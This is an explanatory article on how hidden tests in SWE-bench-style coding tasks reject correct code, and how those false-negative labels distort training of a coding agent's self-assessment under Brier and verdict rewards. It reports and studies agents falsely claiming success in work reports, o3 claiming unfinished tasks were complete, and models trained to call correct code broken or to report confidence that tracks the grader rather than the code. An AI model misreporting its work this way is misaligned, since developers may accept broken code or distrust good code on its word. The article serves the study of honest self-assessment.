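# When hidden tests reject correct code: false negatives in the labels used to score a model's self-assessment

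## How hidden tests come to judge a model's statement about its own code

A coding agent is a language model that works inside a software project. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and finally submits a changed version of the code. It usually also submits a statement, for example that the bug is gone or that part of the job remains undone. The model's self-assessment is its statement of whether its own submission works, given as a verdict (it works or it doesn't) or a probability. Developers can train a model to make truthful self-assessments only if the training process has some record of whether each submission really worked. On real software projects, that record usually comes from hidden tests, which are small programs that check how the code behaves and that the model never sees.

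Hidden tests sometimes reject correct code. They may check a detail that nobody told the model about, or accept only one of several reasonable readings of the task. A model that truthfully said its code works then gets the same score as one that made a false claim.

### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set out the format that later collections adopted. It draws on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users there open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A programmer can try to resolve the issue by submitting a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve.

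Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which suggests that the contributor wrote a test for the issue. A script then split each pull request by file path. Edits to test files became the hidden tests, and the remaining edits became the reference fix (also called the gold patch). They ran the hidden tests before and after applying the reference fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

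The two runs also divide the tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the unfixed code and pass once the reference fix is applied. Every task has at least one, and the average is about nine. Pass-to-pass tests pass in both runs and check that a change hasn't broken existing behaviour. A typical task has around fifty.

The model gets the text of the issue as its task description (195 words on average) and a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix (438,000 lines on average). It does not get the reference fix, the tests or the discussion under the pull request. The evaluation software then applies the model's edit to the snapshot and runs both groups of tests. The submission gets no credit unless every test passes.

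Jimenez and colleagues foresaw one way such tests could be unfair. A fix often introduces a new function, and a test that calls the function by name will fail any fix that names it differently. They excluded tasks of this kind because they thought even a human developer might find them impossible. The exclusion covers only the names of new functions and classes, not other details a test might require.

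SWE-bench was made to measure models, but training tasks are now built the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that earned more reward. In collections such as SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 tasks, the reward is usually 1 if all the hidden tests pass and 0 otherwise, according to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The builders of these collections check beforehand that the reference fix passes the tests and that the unfixed code fails them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this shows that the reward is attainable. The check does not establish whether every correct fix would earn it.

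### Why reward an honest report of failure

A reward for passing tests does not train a model to admit failing them. A failed submission scores 0 whether the model admits the failure or claims success, and if another part of training favours confident reports, claiming success may earn a higher reward.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from recorded sessions between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Of 339 unfaithful claims that agents admitted to after a user objected, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. Users can only object to what they notice, so the share among all unfaithful claims may be different. In one session, an agent repairing a database added some set-up calls and told the user that the missing tables would now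 exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine was discarding every SQL command because each chunk of commands began with a comment.

As Yang and colleagues note, an agent can accurately report that a task is unfinished. Such a report is useful because the developer learns what still needs work, whereas a false report of success may lead the developer to accept the code without checking it.

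According to OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5 models (August 2025), its earlier model o3 sometimes reported that it had completed tasks when it had not. So the company gave gpt-5-thinking coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle, such as missing network access, and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not finish. In OpenAI's evaluation of deception in coding, the deception rate was 0.17 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.47 for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the drop this training explains.

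OpenAI's trainers knew the right answer in advance because they had built the obstacle themselves. With an ordinary bug, nobody knows whether a submission works until somebody checks it. A training run produces far too many submissions to check by hand, but the hidden tests already exist and run automatically.

### Scoring a stated probability

The model hands in its code together with a self-assessment, the tests run, and a formula compares the self-assessment with the result. That result is the label: 1 if all the tests pass, 0 if any test fails. When the self-assessment is a plain verdict, it either agrees with the label or it doesn't. When it is a probability, a common choice of formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the label *a*:

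(*q* − *a*)²

Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% confidence in its code scores 0.01 if the tests pass and 0.81 if they fail. A model that always states 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the true probability. If the label will be 1 with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

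*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the term (*q* − *p*)² depends on what the forecaster states, and it vanishes when *q* equals *p*.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a training reward on this. Their complaint about the plain right-or-wrong reward was that it pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and so encourages confident guessing. They subtract the Brier score from correctness:

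*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². A wrong answer therefore earns 0 if the model had stated a 0% chance of success, and −0.81 if it had stated a 90% chance.

Damani and colleagues proved that a model cannot raise its expected reward by deliberately submitting something certain to fail and saying so, even though the penalty is then zero. A model that states its true chance of success *p* has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the submission more likely to succeed always has the higher expected reward. Some other proper scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, a submission with an accurately stated 30% chance of success has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberate failure reported as certain to fail would receive 0.

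They tested the reward by training a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require several steps. Expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, at nearly the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) applied the idea to agents that act in many steps. At each step the model states how likely the whole task is to succeed, and a Brier reward scores that estimate against the final outcome. In ALFWorld, a text game, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

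Labels were easy to get in these experiments. A program can compare the answer to a factual question with a known answer, and a game records whether the player has reached the goal. A software repository has no built-in record of whether a bug has been fixed, so to use the same reward there, a trainer has to take *a* from the hidden tests.

### When the label is wrong

In the formula, *a* is supposed to mean that the code is correct, but with hidden tests it means that the code passed. Zhang and colleagues call a submission correct if it resolves the problem as the task description states it and breaks no existing behaviour. By that standard, the tests can pass incorrect code and reject correct code.

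| | Hidden tests accept | Hidden tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| Submission is correct | Right label: "it works" is true and scores well | False negative: "it works" is true and scores badly |
| Submission is wrong | False positive: "it works" is false and scores well | Right label: "it works" is false and scores badly |

"Positive" and "negative" refer here to the test result, not to what the model said. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a false positive from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. A submission ignored an option it should have handled but passed because no test tried that option. Under the reward above, a model gains by saying that such code is correct, and it loses by saying the same of a false negative, which is correct code that fails the tests.

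### A false negative from start to finish

The SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520 comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The library's `TfidfVectorizer` converts documents into a matrix of word weights, and its `transform` method took an argument named `copy`. A user noticed that the argument had no effect because the code always passed on `copy=False`. The user opened an issue titled "Copy param ignored in TfidfVectorizer", linked to the two relevant lines and asked whether there was an explanation.

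The user did not say what should happen instead, so a fix could either make the argument work or retire it as unneeded. The maintainers chose to retire it. scikit-learn's December 2019 release notes, *Version 0.22*, list the unused argument as deprecated, meaning that the library would still accept it until its removal in version 0.24.

The pull request that made this change included a test, which became the task's hidden test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of the benchmark that professional developers had screened for such faults, reproduces the test in full. The test calls `transform` with `copy=True` and passes only if the call raises a `DeprecationWarning`, one of Python's standard warnings about features due for removal. The warning's message must also match a set text, which begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version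 0.22" and then names the version that will remove the parameter. The contributors settled on this text in the pull request's discussion, which the model cannot see.

Suppose that a model follows the issue as written. It replaces the hard-coded `copy=False` with the value the caller supplies and confirms that the argument now has an effect. This resolves the problem the user reported and leaves existing behaviour intact. The model gives a 90% probability that its code works. The pass-to-pass tests all pass, but the fail-to-pass test fails because calling `transform` produces no warning. The label is therefore 0, the penalty is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and the total reward is −0.81. With a correct label, the same code and probability would have earned 0.99. If the model had given 10% instead, the penalty would have been only 0.01, even though there was good reason to think the code correct. The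 reward therefore favours predicting the test results over judging the code.

There is some reason to think that deprecation was the better fix and that a careful model should have found it. In the Debian operating system's archived copy of *text.py*, from the later release 0.23.2, a comment in a neighbouring method explains the fixed `copy=False`: the matrix at that point is already a transformed version of the documents. A second copy would therefore do little. But a model that reasoned its way to deprecation would still need the message. It could work out the version numbers if it knew scikit-learn's rule that deprecations last for two minor versions, but not the wording around them, which is why OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

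Even scikit-learn's own later code would fail the test. From version 0.22 on, the project announces deprecations with a `FutureWarning`, because Python hides `DeprecationWarning` by default. The file in Debian's archive contains the message about `copy` in the exact wording the test requires, but as a `FutureWarning`, which the test does not accept. The rule against tests that call newly named functions did not keep the task out of SWE-bench, because everything this test calls existed before the fix.

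The test was reasonable for scikit-learn itself, since the contributors had agreed on a warning and wanted to be sure that users would see it. Zhang and colleagues say more generally that requiring a project's exact message is fair for protecting the project against later breakage, but makes a bad label for the task as stated, because passing then depends on information the model never had.

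## What counts as an overly specific test or an underspecified task

The `copy` test is clearly too specific, because nobody could have worked out the wording of the warning from the issue. Other tests are harder to judge because they require details that a careful developer might infer from the surrounding code, or that most developers would choose without being told. Classifying these tests requires a definition of a fair test.

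*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) starts from a thought experiment. Suppose several competent developers work in the repository and have read the task description, but haven't seen the tests or the reference fix, and each writes a correct fix. If some of these fixes would fail the fail-to-pass tests, the tests are overly specific (Aggarwal and Hu write "overspecified").

A fix counts only if a competent developer could plausibly write it from the description and it handles the reported case and closely related inputs. A test can therefore fairly reject a fix that ignores part of the description or works only for the example the user quoted. Without this limit, hardly any test would be fair, since someone could nearly always come up with an odd fix that it rejects.

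Aggarwal and Hu made a four-point scale for this question and had two language models rate tasks on it. The examples below are invented and come from their instructions to the models.

| Score | What the tests check | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1, directly specified | The behaviour in the description, or its example, almost word for word | A user reports that `q.clear()` leaves items in a queue. The test clears a queue and checks that it is empty. |
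| 2, reasonably specified | Also what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard exception type or the same function on related inputs | A user reports that `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0. The test also tries −2.5. |
| 3, mildly overspecified | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices | A user wants a clear error for an unknown export format. The test requires one exact message. |
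| 4, significantly overspecified | How the developer wrote the fix, for example a private function or a new name absent from the description | Saving a user whose name contains an emoji crashes. The test calls a private helper and requires it to replace the emoji with "?". |

Every reasonable fix passes at scores 1 and 2, and at least one fails at 3 and 4. The difference between 2 and 3 is whether the detail being tested is the only reasonable choice or one of several. The strictest check in any fail-to-pass test sets the score for the whole task, which suits labelling because a single failed test makes the label 0.

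Zhang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They examine each assertion (a single check within a test) separately and consider it faulty if a submission can pass it only with information that neither the description nor the repository provides.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, express the idea with sets of behaviours. In a sound task,

*B*(*T*) ⊆ *B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*G*),

where *B*(*T*) is the behaviour that the tests check, *B*(*P*) is the behaviour that the description requires (including what follows from the repository's documented behaviour), and *B*(*G*) is the behaviour of the reference fix. The reference fix does everything the description requires, and it also contains incidental choices that the description left open. An overly specific test checks one of those choices, so it falls inside *B*(*G*) but outside *B*(*P*). The reference fix passes such a test,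 so the usual check on new tasks does not catch it.

A task is underspecified if its description, read together with the repository, allows several reasonable solutions that behave differently. This causes false negatives only if a test rejects one of those solutions. Yao and colleagues describe a task from the DeepSWE benchmark in which a program should write its output to a file when the user gives a destination such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The description does not make clear whether the file's path may contain a colon. The reference fix allows it and many submissions don't, but no official test uses such a path, so both kinds of solution can pass.

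### Four ways a correct fix can fail

The simplest kind of overly specific test requires a detail that the task description leaves open. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of pylint-4551. The pylint project includes a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, and a user wanted those diagrams to include type hints. The contributor who added them wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. A solution without a function of that name fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams. The task got into SWE-bench despite the rule against such tests.

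The task django-16667 leaves a return value unspecified. Django is a Python framework for websites, and one of its date-entry widgets crashed with an `OverflowError` when a request contained an enormous year. The widget already had a handler for other invalid dates, which returned the submitted numbers joined by hyphens. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) examined submissions from fifteen coding agents. Thirteen followed that example and extended the handler to catch the `OverflowError`, so an oversized year came back as "9223372036854775808-12-1". The test requires "0-0-0", the string the reference fix returns, and none of the fifteen agents passed.

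Tests can also cover work that the task description doesn't mention. SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for solutions of *xⁿ* ≡ *a* (mod *p*). If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The description of sympy-18199 covers only this omission. The pull request also fixed two other issues in the function, and its release note lists support for composite moduli. The tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

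Aggarwal and Hu's example of the same fault, django-13794, is less obvious. A user reported that Django's `add` filter returned an empty string when joining an ordinary string to a "lazy" one, whose text Django works out only when it is needed. One fail-to-pass test requires that two lazy *integers* can be added with `+`. A developer who repairs only the filter will pass the filter's tests but fail this one, which needs a change to Django's lazy objects. The extra requirement is probably there because the original contributor made the repair in the lazy objects.

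A third possibility is that the description has several reasonable readings and the tests accept only one. This was part of the problem in the scikit-learn task, where a developer could either make `copy` work or retire it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a smaller example in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, their repair of SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks and written requirements. The instructions for a task from the project vuls told the agent to fall back on the name of an application's bundle directory. Two of the four agent set-ups in their study reported the directory's full name, `Sample.app`, but the test expects `Sample` because the reference fix strips the suffix.

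Finally, the description can contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a SWE-Bench Pro task from OpenLibrary, a book catalogue, whose description called for a single space where the hidden test required two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. In pylint-4661, a user wanted pylint to follow a standard for where programs keep their files and named `~/.local/share` as the place for its data, but the test requires the cache directory. Aggarwal and Hu found that none of the 30 highest-ranked public submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolves this task.

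Some contradictions arise because maintainers revised the expected behaviour in discussion after the issue was written. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) found such cases by comparing issues with the pull requests that resolved them. A model that follows the original text is then trying to meet a requirement the project had already dropped.

### Three meanings of "underspecified"

The names for these faults vary from one report to the next, and even OpenAI has changed its own.

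| | OpenAI, August 2024 | OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test fixes an open detail | Overly specific test | Narrow test | Overly strict test | Unstated test requirement |
| Test covers work outside the description | Test unrelated to the issue | Wide test | Underspecified prompt | Unstated test requirement |
| Several readings, tests accept one | Underspecified issue | No separate term | No separate term | Unstated test requirement |
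| Description contradicts the tests | No separate term | No separate term | Misleading prompt | Spec–test contradiction |

The term "underspecified" causes the most confusion. In OpenAI's 2024 screening, developers followed the *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* to rate the clarity of each issue from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the issue made clear what a solution required, a 1 that it left some blanks but had a sensible interpretation, a 2 that it was vague enough to leave the solution unclear, and a 3 that it was almost impossible to understand. OpenAI called an issue underspecified if it got a 2 or 3. Annotators could give either rating regardless of what the tests checked.

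OpenAI's July 2026 review of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, defines "underspecified prompts" as those that omit requirements that hidden tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer. A footnote equates this category with the earlier "wide tests". It is narrower than the 2024 "underspecified" label because a vague prompt counts only if a test enforces the missing part. But it can also include clearly written issues. The description of sympy-18199 states its one request plainly, and none of its three annotators can have rated its clarity worse than 1, since the task is in SWE-bench Verified. It would still be an underspecified prompt under the July definition. A rise or fall in "underspecified" tasks between the two reports would therefore mean very little.

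Yao and colleagues use the term differently again. They call a prompt underspecified when it only implies some behaviour that the reference fix implements and no official test checks, as with the colon in the file path. Such a prompt causes no false negatives.

Wang and colleagues also set a different threshold, calling an issue incomplete only if a maintainer had to ask the reporter for missing information. This is more objective than an annotator's impression of vagueness, but it will miss many of the cases that matter for labels. If an issue doesn't specify a return value, for example, the maintainer can choose one and has no reason to ask.

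### One gap with two sides

With an open detail, extra work or an ambiguous request, the tests require something that the description does not specify. One could often blame either the test or the description. The 2024 instructions had a second scale from 0 to 3 for whether the tests accept all reasonable solutions, and scikit-learn-14520 is an example on both scales, with a 2 for an unclear issue and a 3 for unsuitable tests.

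Changing either the task description or the tests can often close the gap between them. The project moto imitates Amazon's cloud services so that developers can test their programs without using the real ones. In moto-4846, a user reported that removing a permission that doesn't exist raised no error, whereas the real service raises a `ResourceNotFoundException`. The test also requires a particular error message, so Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to the description that gave the message. A model with 9 billion parameters solved the original task in none of eight attempts and the amended one in seven.

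Aggarwal and Hu loosened the test instead of changing the task description. In django-11790, the username field of a login form had lost its `maxlength` attribute in the page's HTML, and a user wanted it back. The original test requires the stored value to be the integer 255. A fix that stores the text "255", as one of Django's own field types does, produces identical HTML but fails. The loosened test checks for `maxlength="255"` in the rendered field. Either kind of repair would have worked for both tasks, since the moto test could have checked only the type of exception and the Django description could have specified an integer.

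Adding a sentence to the task description works less well when the test checks how the contributor happened to write the fix. In dvc-4005, the test calls the method `DvcTree.open` directly, so Zhang and colleagues had to name it in the description, which also showed the model where to make the repair. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks where stating the requirement would have revealed the solution.

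When the description and the test contradict each other, adding a sentence to the description would only give the model two conflicting instructions. Somebody has to decide whether the description or the test is wrong, then correct it. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from the project webclients, the description declares an argument of type `Element`, but the test passes a `Document`. Dan and colleagues judged the test to be wrong and dropped the task, because they did not edit tests to match descriptions.

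### Correct on which reading?

The same repairs often work for an open detail and for an ambiguous request, but the two differ in what a model can truthfully say about its code. In pylint-4551, the name of the helper function makes no difference to the person who wanted better diagrams. A fix without `get_annotation` can do what that person asked for on any reading of the issue, in which case the model can truthfully say that its code works, and a label of 0 is wrong.

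Code that makes `copy` work is correct if the request was for a working argument, but not if the library should retire the argument. Under the generous standard in Aggarwal and Hu's question, a fix is correct if a competent developer could reasonably have written it from the description, so the label of 0 is a false negative. If "correct" instead means what the maintainers wanted, the label is right.

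Suppose a model assigns a probability of about 100% that its code makes `copy` work, and 60% that the maintainers want this. An honest answer is then close to 100% if the question is whether the code satisfies a reasonable reading of the issue, and 60% if the question is whether the code delivers what the maintainers want.

The 60% is arguably useful, because a developer who hears it learns that the request was ambiguous and can clear up the misunderstanding. Doubt about the name of a helper function doesn't help the developer in this way. If a model gave pylint-4551 a low probability because the tests might import a function it hadn't thought of, the user would wrongly doubt good diagrams. Hidden tests produce the same 0 in both situations, so a trainer can't tell from the label alone which kind of doubt would have been worth reporting.

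The scope of a request can be as unclear as its content. In MONAI-2454, a user reported that the function `ToTensor()` added an unwanted dimension to "a numpy array with 0 dims". The user traced the fault to a NumPy function and demonstrated it with the plain integer 2. The hidden test checks arrays but also passes the integer 5 to `ToTensor()`, which a fix for arrays alone does not handle. Zhang and colleagues had two families of language models judge the test, and their verdicts differed. One verdict was that the report concerned arrays only. The other was that the user had named the root cause and shown it on an integer, so a fix that left integers broken had not resolved the issue. Both verdicts are defensible, and either is consistent with Aggarwal and Hu's phrase "closely related inputs".

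### Hard cases

A test may fairly require a name that is missing from the description if the existing code makes the name clear. Zhang and colleagues do not count a naming convention as a fault when a developer could infer it from that code. In its review of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each repository because nearby code often resolves what looks ambiguous in the description. Aggarwal and Hu's judges see only the description and the tests, even though they are asked about developers who know the repository. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that this can lead the judges to flag fair tests and miss unfair ones.

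Models can also use information from training that is in neither the description nor the repository. The tests for django-14725 need a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. While working on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The tests are still overly specific under the thought experiment, because the imagined developers have not seen the fix. But a model that recalls Django's history can pass them, while an equally good programmer who doesn't may write a correct fix and fail.

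A test that requires exact wording is harder to judge when a model can sometimes guess the wording. In pandas-53409, a user asked the pandas project to deprecate passing JSON text directly to `read_json`, and the hidden test requires the project's own warning message. Zhang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model passed in two of eight attempts, but that doesn't make the requirement fair, because a differently worded warning would have informed users just as well. In astropy-13033, the required text also fits the request poorly. As Wang and colleagues point out, the user wanted an exception that says which required columns are missing, but the message in the test lists the columns expected at the start of the table and those found there. The test would reject an exception that just named the missing column, even though that would answer the request more directly.

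The definitions differ on tests that require a choice nearly every developer would make. Aggarwal and Hu tell their judges to flag a test that rejects any reasonable alternative, even if most developers would make the same choice as the test's author. Under the 2024 instructions, tests that accept most correct solutions but reject some unusual ones get a 1, which OpenAI treated as minor. The difference showed up in four tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had set aside as known to be fair. The 2024 annotators had found no problem with the tests, and at least 90% of the top submissions resolve each task. Both judges still flagged them, for requirements such as a fixed order in a list without duplicates or a particular array shape.

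The judges have a point under Aggarwal and Hu's own question, because a developer who reasonably chose another order would fail. But if almost no one chooses another order, the test makes almost no labels wrong. The score from 1 to 4 records whether a reasonable fix can fail and what kind of detail would cause the failure, but not how often this happens. Measuring that requires the acceptance rate, which is the probability that the hidden tests accept a correct submission. This rate depends on the choices a particular model tends to make. It must be close to 1 for the top submissions on the four disputed tasks, but it was 0 for all of them on django-16667 if the thirteen extended handlers count as correct.

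## What a scoring rule teaches when correct code is rejected

Once the acceptance rate falls below 1, a model no longer gets its best score by stating the probability that its code is correct. The size of the error follows from three numbers. Let *c* be the probability that the submission is correct, as far as the model can judge, let *a* be the acceptance rate, and let *f* be the probability that the tests pass a wrong submission. (Earlier formulas used *a* for the label. From here on the label is *y*.) A submission can pass because it is correct and the tests accept it, or because it is wrong and they miss the fault, so its chance of passing is

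*p* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*.

The expected Brier score is lowest when the model states the true probability that the label will be 1. That probability is *p*, but the truthful answer to "does your code work?" is *c*. The difference between them is

*c* − *p* = *c*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *c*)*f*.

The first term is the probability that the code is correct and rejected, and the second is the probability that it is wrong and accepted. The two can cancel, but not when the code is very likely correct and the tests are strict. At *c* = 0.9, for example, the second term can't exceed 0.1.

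Suppose that *c* = 0.9, *a* = 0.6 and *f* = 0. The submission passes with probability 0.54. If the model states 0.9, its penalty is 0.01 in the 54% of cases where the tests pass and 0.81 in the 46% where they fail, which averages 0.378. If it states 0.54, the average is 0.248. The truthful report's average penalty is 0.13 higher, so a training algorithm that minimises the penalty will move the model away from it.

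With *f* = 0, the gap is *c*(1 − *a*), so it widens as the model gets better at programming and *c* rises. A model whose code is always correct should state a confidence of 0.6 on these tasks, and that number depends only on the tests.

The scoring rule works as intended here, since it elicits the probability of whatever outcome the trainer records. The best report would be the same under any other proper scoring rule. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method for training calibrated reasoning models, uses the same reward of correctness minus the Brier score, so it depends on the labels in the same way.

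### When the model gives only a verdict

Suppose instead that the model's verdict must be either "it works" or "it doesn't", and that it earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. If the code passes the tests with probability *p*, "it works" earns *p* on average and "it doesn't" earns 1 − *p*, so the model scores higher by calling its code broken whenever *p* is below one half. If wrong code never passes, *p* equals *ca*, where *c* is the chance that the code is correct and *a* is the rate at which the tests accept correct code. Calling the code broken then scores higher when *a* is below 0.5 for code that is certainly correct, or below about 0.56 for code with a 90% chance of being correct.

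At *a* = 0.6, answering "it works" still scores better, by 0.54 to 0.46. At *a* = 0.5, the model scores better by saying the code doesn't work, even though it is 90% likely to be correct.

A trainer who worries about false claims of success might penalise them more heavily. Suppose "it works" scores 1 if the tests pass and −*k* if they fail, while "it doesn't work" scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the tests pass, claiming success has a positive expected score only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so the model scores better on average by calling even perfect code broken if the tests are less than 75% likely to accept it. A heavier penalty therefore makes the model call more correct code broken, even though it looks like a stricter demand for honesty.

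These statements are about expected rewards, and actual training might not follow them. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a similar comparison. In its coding experiments, a model saw a short Python function and called it either correct, for a fixed reward that nobody checked, or buggy, for a larger reward if it supplied an input on which the function really failed. On a buggy function, answering "buggy" has the higher expected reward if the model finds such inputs often enough. The paper covers seven set-ups, including logic problems and school mathematics. Whenever the honest answer had the higher expected reward at the start, the model did not end up abandoning it. Some runs that started slightly below that threshold also stayed honest, because training improved the model's success rate soon enough. Comparing expected rewards seems to be a good first guide to the result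 of training, though not an exact one.

When Bottman and Oblomkov set the reward for finding bugs at three times the break-even level, two code models called more correct functions buggy. The share of correct functions that the models called correct fell from 80% to 45% in one and from 74% to 52% in the other. The researchers attribute this to updates on buggy functions that also changed the verdict on correct ones. A model that learns to call its correct code wrong on tasks with overly strict tests might similarly start to do so on tasks with fair tests, at least until it can tell the two apart. The parallel is only suggestive, though, because their models judged functions written by somebody else and a large reward caused the shift.

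### Why this differs from random noise

If every task had the same *a* and *f*, the damage would be fairly easy to undo. The chance of passing can be rewritten as

*p* = *f* + (*a* − *f*)*c*,

which rises in a straight line with *c* as long as the tests pass correct code more often than wrong code. A model that forecasts the tests would still give higher numbers to better code. Anyone who knew the two rates could also convert its forecasts back. In the example, 0.54 divided by 0.6 is 0.9.

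A trainer could even build the conversion into the score. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) describes scores that use a noisy outcome but have the same best forecast, on average, as a proper score against the true outcome. If wrong code never passes, one such score charges *q*² when the tests fail and

[(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *a*)*q*²] / *a*

when they pass. With *c* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.6, the expected charge works out at 0.9(1 − *q*)² + 0.1*q*². This is what the Brier score would charge with perfect labels, so the model does best by stating 0.9 again. The catch is that the trainer must know the error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020), a report on forecasting which published studies will replicate, describes finding a substitute for the truth with known error rates as the remaining challenge.

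A given test suite always accepts or always rejects a given submission, so an acceptance rate describes the uncertainty of a model that can't see the tests. The rate is an average over tasks that look alike to the model, and it can differ greatly between kinds of task. Aggarwal and Hu found that the 30 highest-ranked submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolve 31% of the tasks with tests that both judges had rated as overspecified, and 88% of the rest. A gap of more than 50 percentage points remained when they compared tasks of similar difficulty. Some of that gap may still reflect harder programming, because a low pass rate doesn't show that the rejected code was correct.

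The task description often contains clues to how strict the tests are. A model is less likely to pass if the issue asks for a new warning without giving its wording, and more likely to pass if the issue includes an example of the expected output. Over many tasks, a model can learn to estimate its chance of passing from such clues.

Suppose that half of the tasks are clear, and their tests accept correct code 95% of the time. The other half leave out some wording that the tests require, so those tests accept correct code only 10% of the time. The model's code has a 90% chance of being correct on either kind of task, and wrong code never passes.

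| What the model states | Clear tasks | Tasks with missing wording | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that its code is correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| The overall pass rate | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| The pass rate for each kind of task | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A model gets the lowest penalty by distinguishing the two kinds of task and reporting very different confidence in equally good code. The difference between 0.86 and 0.09 reflects a prediction of whether the grader will accept the code, and contains no information about the code itself.

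Correcting for the average no longer works either. Dividing the two forecasts by the average acceptance rate of 0.525 gives 1.63 and 0.17, and the first isn't a valid probability. The forecasts can also put submissions in the wrong order. On a clear task, code with only a 60% chance of being correct gets a forecast of 0.57, while the better code on the other kind of task gets 0.09. A developer who started with the submissions with the lowest forecasts would check the better code before the worse code. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the order is preserved under a broad range of noise that varies from case to case, but tests that differ this much fall outside that range.

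Checking the model's calibration against the same tests would not reveal the problem. When the model outputs 0.86, its code passes about 86% of the time, and when it outputs 0.09, its code passes 9% of the time, so its measured calibration error is zero.

### Whether longer training helps

Research on noisy rewards has mostly been reassuring about false negatives. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO, a widely used algorithm that has a model make several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their model the reward is wrong at two rates, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Everything depends on the difference

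*J* = *a* − *f*.

If *J* is positive, training eliminates wrong solutions. If it is negative, wrong solutions take over, and if it is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong solutions. As long as *J* stays positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends up. At *J* = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with perfect rewards. False negatives also slow the last stretch of training, where the share of wrong solutions after *t* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* rather than 1/*t*². Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors added to the rewards, and found that training changed direction at *J* = 0, as predicted.

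By this analysis, the noise in the example with *a* = 0.6 and *f* = 0 delays learning to program, but the model would eventually write only correct code. The noise can, however, permanently shift the model's self-assessment. The best report tends to *a* as *c* tends to 1, so the model's stated confidence settles at 0.6, and more training brings it closer to that figure rather than to 1.

The analysis also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the solution is correct, so every correct solution is equally likely to pass. Rad and colleagues allow for several correct approaches to a problem, and in their model the one most common at the start eventually replaces the others. With overly specific tests, some correct approaches are more likely to pass than others, and a rarer approach could become dominant because it happens to match the tests.

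*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on suites whose naturally occurring errors made them too lenient. As the theory predicts for a positive *J*, wrong solutions that passed the tests did not become more common with training in any of the three model families. Yet close to half of the undeserved reward went to solutions with real bugs, and these were concentrated on tasks that an analysis of the code could identify in advance. An average error rate would have hidden this concentration. The errors in this study were false positives, but an average can equally hide where false negatives are concentrated.

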